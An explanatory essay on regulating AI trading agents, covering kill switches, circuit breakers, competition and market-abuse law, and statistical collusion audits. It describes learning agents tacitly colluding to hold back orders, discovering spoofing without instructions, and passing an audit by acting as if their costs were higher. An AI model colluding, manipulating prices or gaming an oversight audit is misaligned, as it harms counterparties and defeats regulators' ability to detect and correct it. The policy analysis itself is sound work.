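Choosing the signal is hard. A price fall doesn't show whether faulty models or bad news caused it. Spreads would have been misleading in 2010 because they stayed narrow while the price dropped. Berman reports that offers close to the current price had been stable for most of the day, while the total number of contracts that buyers were willing to take fell from about 100,000 in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and 1,000 a few minutes later. A trigger set at 20% of the morning's total would have gone off before the worst of the price fall. But one day's data isn't enough to tell how many false alarms that trigger would produce in a year, and the trigger wouldn't show which agents were at fault.

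To stop those agents, the operator would have to know which orders were theirs. EU and UK exchanges already collect a code for the algorithm behind each order, but the code does not show which model the algorithm uses or who supplied it. In 2010 the SEC needed about three months to put the share market's order data into one database. The US has since built a combined audit trail, but firms can wait until the next morning to send their data, too late for a kill switch. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants firms to be able to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Those records would help a great deal with investigations, but during a crash the exchange would need the same information attached to each order.

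Firms would also have a reason to avoid the "AI" label if it meant being cut off in a crisis. A firm could have the model write a recommendation and let a simple program, or a person clicking a button, send the order. A rule based on what the orders do, such as how fast an agent is selling into a falling market, would be harder to avoid and would also catch faulty programs that use no AI, such as Knight Capital's router.

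### Frozen positions and missing market makers

Stopping an agent doesn't close the positions it has opened. Suppose a firm's market-making agent has just bought £10 million of UK shares and is selling index futures on a foreign exchange to hedge against a fall in prices. If a kill switch stops the agent after it has sold £4 million of futures, the firm is left with £6 million of unhedged shares and would lose £300,000 on them if prices fell 5%. If 50 firms are in the same position, they hold £300 million of unhedged shares that they may all want to sell as soon as trading resumes.

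The operator could let stopped agents make only trades that reduce their risk. That would help a firm in the middle of a hedge, but in a crash most such trades are sales, so the switch would allow the selling it was meant to stop. It seems more sensible to have a person or a simpler program take charge and reduce the agents' positions slowly. The firm would need to build and test that program in advance. In 2010 some firms went back to trading by hand and could handle only a few of the stocks they usually traded.

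The biggest danger is that a kill switch removes the buyers. Suppose traders want to sell 800 units in a falling market, 500 of them because of a faulty model. Buyers will take 600 near the current price, and AI market makers that are working correctly account for 450 of those.

| Action | Units for sale | Units that buyers will take | Share of selling without a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 600 | 25% |
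| Stop every AI agent | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Stop only the faulty agents | 300 | 600 | None |

Stopping every AI agent ends the faulty selling but makes it harder for everyone else to sell, because it also removes market makers. Stopping only the faulty agents works very well, but someone has to identify them within seconds. If that isn't possible, a short halt for the whole market is safer than stopping only the AI agents, because no one has to sell while the market makers are missing. A halt doesn't give anyone cash, though, so a fund that must make a payment that day may still need the automatic lending discussed earlier.

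An AI-only switch is therefore hard to justify unless exchanges can tell agents apart in real time. Common halts for shares, futures and funds would be more useful, as would a fast way for exchanges to cut off a single firm or model once they have identified it. An exchange could also keep accepting cancellations from a stopped agent, so that the agent is not stuck with outdated offers.

### Fast feedback and slow harm

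Even for fast chain reactions, the timing of a halt matters. In the earlier example, a value trader and a trend-follower made a price swing between about 15 above an asset's value and 15 below it. Suppose a halt erases the trend-follower's record of the last price change, and trading reopens at the price where it stopped. If the halt comes when the price is 15 too high, the swings continue at about 16, but if it comes two periods later, when the price is only 3.8 too high, they shrink to about 4.

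Circuit breakers respond to large price moves, so they tend to act near the peak, where a halt alone helps these two traders least. A halt works much better if other investors use the time to send orders. If their orders reopen the price at 3 above the asset's value instead of 15, and the trend-follower ignores that change too, the later swings are only about 3. So the reopening auction matters at least as much as the length of the halt. Similarly, a halt is useful against a faulty agent mainly if its owner uses the time to fix it or switch it off.

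Collusion does not produce the large price moves that trigger a circuit breaker. When the two traders in the small market hold back, they move the price by 6 instead of 8, so their market looks calmer than a competitive one. A 15-minute halt would not change a Q-learning agent's table, so the agent would resume the same cautious orders afterwards. The follower that earns 9 while its rival earns 18 would still be the follower when trading resumed. The London snipers, who made about £2 from an average race, also profited from price moves far too small to approach a 5% band.

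## Can the law reach harm that no one intended?

Suppose two rival firms each train a trading agent, and both agents learn to buy 3 units in the two-trader market instead of 4. The firms have never spoken to each other, and neither knows that its agent is buying less. Each firm earns 18 per period instead of 16, at the sellers' expense. If two human traders had agreed to do this, they could face criminal charges in the United States. But most of the relevant laws do not apply without an agreement or a guilty intention.

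### Agreement in competition law

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. But firms can also keep prices high just by anticipating one another's reactions, which lawyers call tacit collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) notes that the Supreme Court described this in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". Courts once required less evidence, and rulings from 1939 and 1946 found illegal collusion without proof that the firms had communicated.

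A court can infer a secret agreement from parallel behaviour only if other evidence tends to rule out independent action. Acting against one's own interest can count as such evidence. The sellers' lawyers might point out that each agent could have raised its earnings to 20.25 in any one period by buying 4.5 units. The firms would reply that their agents learned separately, and their training logs would support this claim.

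EU and UK competition law also bans "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination that still requires some contact between the firms. In a 1993 case about wood pulp producers, the EU's top court held that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains them. For AI systems, separate learning is a plausible explanation. Laws against abusing a dominant position do not require an agreement, but two firms among many trading the same share would rarely be dominant.

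### Purpose and recklessness in US market law

A separate law on manipulation, Section 9 of the US Securities Exchange Act, bans certain trades that create a false appearance of activity or move a price, but only if the trader makes them "for the purpose of" misleading others or getting them to trade. The two agents placed small, genuine orders, and nobody had such a purpose.

In futures markets, proving price manipulation traditionally required specific intent, according to the law firm Clifford Chance. In 2011, the CFTC adopted a rule that requires proof only that a trader deceived others recklessly, meaning with carelessness so extreme that "it is very difficult to believe the actor was not aware". Deception can break the rule without affecting the price. The rule does not cover ordinary negligence or innocent errors, even if they move the price by 10%.

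Senator Carl Levin wanted firms to prove that their conduct was not manipulative, but the CFTC left the burden of proof with the accuser. It also declined to rule out treating a firm as knowing everything its employees know between them, a theory on which US courts disagree. That theory could matter for learning agents. Suppose a developer knows that an agent cancels nearly all its large buy orders, and a trader knows that it usually sells just before it cancels. Neither knows enough to recognise spoofing, but their combined knowledge would be sufficient.

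The CFTC requires intent "beyond recklessness" for spoofing, according to guidance quoted in a court document on Justia. A US jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015 after his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would use decoy orders. If a learning agent discovers spoofing by itself, there are no such instructions to use as evidence of intent.

Some US provisions depend on effects rather than intent. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) discusses a ban on buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, which the CFTC had proposed to enforce whatever the trader intended. The CFTC can also prohibit other practices that disrupt fair trading. The SEC can restrict a practice during extreme volatility if the practice has contributed to such volatility before and is reasonably certain to do so again.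 These powers might be used against agents that create bubbles, but they fit the first case badly because agents that hold back make the market look calmer.

### Effects in EU and UK market law

European law on manipulation relies much less on state of mind. The EU's main provision, *Article 12 Market manipulation*, covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false signals about supply, demand or price, or that keep a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". Neither part mentions intent. The UK kept almost the same wording after leaving the EU. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice, but only a regulator can decide which practices are accepted.

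The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) protects a company from liability if it took all reasonable measures to prevent market abuse and an employee committed it anyway. The protection refers to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a company might not be able to use it when the abuse comes from its software. A court could, however, apply the same reasoning to that case.

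Intent does matter in criminal cases. An article of the EU's criminal directive, reprinted by Better Regulation, requires countries to make manipulation a crime at least in serious cases and "when committed intentionally". The UK's own offence requires an intention to create a false impression.

The table applies these laws to the two agents that hold back and to an agent that learns to spoof without instructions.

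| Law | What the accuser must show | Agents that hold back | Agent that learns to spoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| US antitrust | An agreement | Not covered | Not covered |
| US securities (section 9) | A purpose of misleading others or getting them to trade | Not covered | Covered only if someone at the firm had that purpose |
| US futures, fraud rule | Deception that was at least reckless | Not covered | Covered if the firm ignored clear warnings |
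| US futures, spoofing | Intent to cancel the orders | Not covered | Hard to prove |
| EU and UK competition | An agreement or concerted practice | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU and UK market abuse (civil) | A false signal or artificial price, or the likelihood of one | Possible but difficult | Covered |

The first case is difficult even under the European rules. When the agents hold back, the price ends 6 below the asset's worth, compared with 4 when they compete. A regulator could call that price artificial, but the competitive price is also too low, and every order is genuine. The regulator would have to say how far a price must be from the competitive one before the trading is illegal.

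### Goldstein's argument for a new standard

Goldstein's simulated agents collude without communication or intent. He argues that regulators require evidence of one or the other because they believe people can hardly sustain collusion without it. He concludes that this approach "may need to be amended" for markets with non-human traders, but does not propose a replacement. He thinks the case for amending it is even stronger for coordinated manipulation, which he called "potentially more disturbing", according to The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

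One reason for the present rule is that tacit collusion is rare among people. Hartline and colleagues quote another from Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice. He wrote in 1988 that parallel pricing was undesirable but that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". A court cannot sensibly order a manager to ignore how competitors will react.

But a court could order a firm to change its software. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, removing the previous price from the agents' information ended their collusion when noise was low. This remedy would be crude, because agents also use past prices for legitimate purposes, and it would not help with agents that are cautious because of learning errors. Still, because a court could order such a change, Breyer's reason is also weaker for software than for people, which strengthens Goldstein's case on collusion.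 His case on manipulation is weaker in Europe, where the civil rules already apply without proof of intent.

### Cases about shared software

Recent enforcement has concentrated on competitors that use the same pricing software. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords. The government argued that landlords were sharing confidential information through the software and using it to align their rents (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*). In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current confidential data to set rents.

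Using the same software as a competitor is not illegal by itself. In August 2025 a US appeals court ruled against customers who had sued Las Vegas hotels over their licensing of the same pricing software. It held that the licences did not restrain trade.

Neither case covers firms that train their agents separately. The RealPage case would be more relevant if one supplier sold agents to many trading firms and trained those agents on the firms' confidential orders. According to Hartline, Long and Zhang, a supplier could also be liable for recommending an algorithm that it knew would keep prices above the competitive level. There appears to be no public case yet against trading firms whose agents independently learned to hold back.

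### Liability for foreseeable harm

One proposal is to make a firm liable for harm that it should have foreseen, whether or not it intended the harm. Suppose a firm tests its agent in ten simulated markets, and in eight of them the agents cut their orders from 4 units to 3. If the firm releases the agent anyway, it would be hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the result. The law would also have to cover firms that ran no tests, because otherwise a firm could avoid liability by not testing. European law already applies a similar standard to people who spread information that they "ought to have known" was false.

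The main objection is that a firm cannot foresee how its rivals' agents will behave. Even identical training can lead to different behavior. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiment, only some training runs produced agents that punished price cuts. A firm that tested an agent from one of the other runs would have had no warning. Large fines for such unpredictable results could discourage firms from using any learning agents, even those that make markets more competitive.

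A milder rule would make firms repay their gains without treating them as wrongdoers. In the example, each firm would return 2 per period. Nobody would have to prove intent or foresight, but the regulator would need to estimate what each firm would have earned under competition. If it estimated 15 instead of the correct 16, it would demand 3 per period from each firm, 50% too much.

### A duty to test and monitor

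Another option is to punish firms for poor supervision of their agents, as the SEC did with Knight Capital. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, leans toward this approach in *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026). It warns that learning agents may discover spoofing or tacit collusion without bad intent, and says firms remain fully accountable for the results.

The AFM wants firms to keep records of each model version, retraining, change of objective and human intervention. It also wants regulators to watch how agents behave in live trading, because later training can weaken built-in limits. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* reports that in 2026, firms' yearly self-assessments under the EU's RTS 6 rules will focus partly on AI.

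Monitoring also makes the existing US rules more useful. Suppose a firm's system reports on 1 March that an agent cancels 97% of its large buy orders and profits by selling before it cancels them. If the agent is still doing this on 1 April, the firm has ignored a clear warning, and the CFTC could reasonably argue that the firm was reckless. The law might then reach the harm done in March, though not the harm done before the alert.

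Existing duties may be enough to deal with spoofing, which leaves a recognisable pattern of cancelled orders. EU firms, for example, must already monitor their trading for signs of manipulation. These duties are much less likely to be enough for agents that hold back, because ordinary surveillance does not search for orders that are too small, and the firm makes more money if nobody finds them. The AFM leaves open whether authorities need new powers when interactions between models disrupt the market.

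### What a statistical audit measures

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test that needs no evidence of intent or communication. They designed it for sellers that set prices, but the two-trader market shows how it works. The test measures how much more an agent would have earned by consistently replacing one choice with another. This is the swap regret described earlier, which they call calibrated regret.

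When both agents buy 4 units, neither could have earned more by changing its own order, so their regret is zero. When both buy 3, each has a regret of 2.25 per period because it could have earned that much more by buying 4.5. An agent with low regret passes the audit because it is already competing as hard as its immediate interest requires. The risk that a larger order would provoke retaliation does not excuse an order of 3, because the audit deliberately leaves out the rival's later response.

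Any rule against parallel behaviour risks punishing ordinary competition. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more during the week because demand is higher. The audit allows this as long as each hotel's price is its best response to that demand. A firm can also pass the audit whatever its rivals do, and without having to predict their behaviour, because its agent only has to respond well to it.

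A simpler audit would compare the agent's results with those of the best single price, but it could miss collusion. In one of Hartline, Long and Zhang's examples, a seller can tell which buyers are unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all buyers would have earned more, so the seller passes the simpler audit. The calibrated version looks separately at the times when the seller charged 0.66 and finds that 0.60 would have earned more.

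### The data an audit needs

For every round, the regulator needs the price the agent posted, the amount it sold, and the probability it gave to each possible price. It also needs a plausible range for the seller's costs. It does not need the source code, which may contain trade secrets and reveals little about how a neural network behaves. The audit uses data from real sales, so an agent cannot pass by behaving well only in a laboratory, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

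The probabilities help the regulator estimate what other prices would have earned. If an agent posts a price of $5 in 2% of rounds, each sale at $5 counts as 50 sales, to represent the rounds in which it posted something else. This is accurate on average but very noisy, so the audit needs a lot of data. The number of rounds that guarantees a given margin of error is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p/ε)² × (1/π + 1)²,

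where k is the number of possible prices, p the highest price, ε the margin of error, α the accepted chance of a wrong result and π the lowest probability the agent gives to any price.

With 10 prices, a margin of error equal to 5% of the highest price, a 5% chance of a wrong result and a minimum probability of 1% for each price, the audit needs about 6.8 billion rounds (T). An agent that changed its quote 1,000 times a second would need 289 US trading days to complete them. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a practical audit might need much less time. More random pricing would shorten the audit but cost the agent money. In this example, the random prices could cost up to 10% of the highest price per round.

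Hartline, Wang and Zhang later removed the requirement that an agent try every price. For prices the agent never posts, they assume the least favourable results that fit the data, so it cannot pass by avoiding the prices that would expose it. They also show that if an agent learns slowly, the regulator can estimate its probabilities from the prices it posted over time.

### Mistakes an audit could make

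An agent can pass the audit by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found that Q-learning sellers' high prices looked competitive when the regulator allowed too wide a range of costs. In the two-trader market, an order of 3 is the best response for an agent with an extra cost of 3 per unit. A trading firm could attribute that extra cost to the risk it was taking, which might be true if the firm were cautious.

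The audit can also fail agents that do not collude. The leader described earlier, which always buys 6, has a regret of 2.25, the same as an agent that holds back, even though the leader's aggressive trading reduces the sellers' losses. A fund that splits a large purchase over a day might fail because it passes up trades that look profitable when the audit considers each moment separately. Over-cautious agents would also fail, even though their restraint comes from a learning error.

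A failed audit should not be automatic proof of an offence in financial markets. US lawyers distinguish between a per se rule, which bans conduct without examining its effects, and a rule of reason, which considers the circumstances. Hartline, Wang and Zhang present their audit mainly as a per se rule but would use the rule of reason to decide which costs are believable. Trading firms' costs change with their holdings and the market's volatility, so their audits would probably need the rule of reason much more often than those of ordinary sellers.

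A supervisor could first use the audit to choose which agents to investigate. It could then ask the firm using each agent to place some larger orders at random, as suggested earlier, to find out whether rivals punish them. If they do, or if the firm's own agent is merely too cautious, the supervisor could set a deadline for retraining the agent and fine the firm only if it kept using the agent unchanged. In the opening case, neither firm would pay a fine for what its agent had learned without its knowledge, but each would have to correct the agent once the supervisor showed it the results. This would require a new legal duty, because current competition law allows a firm to keep using such an agent even after discovering what it has learned, as long as the firm has no agreement with its rival.
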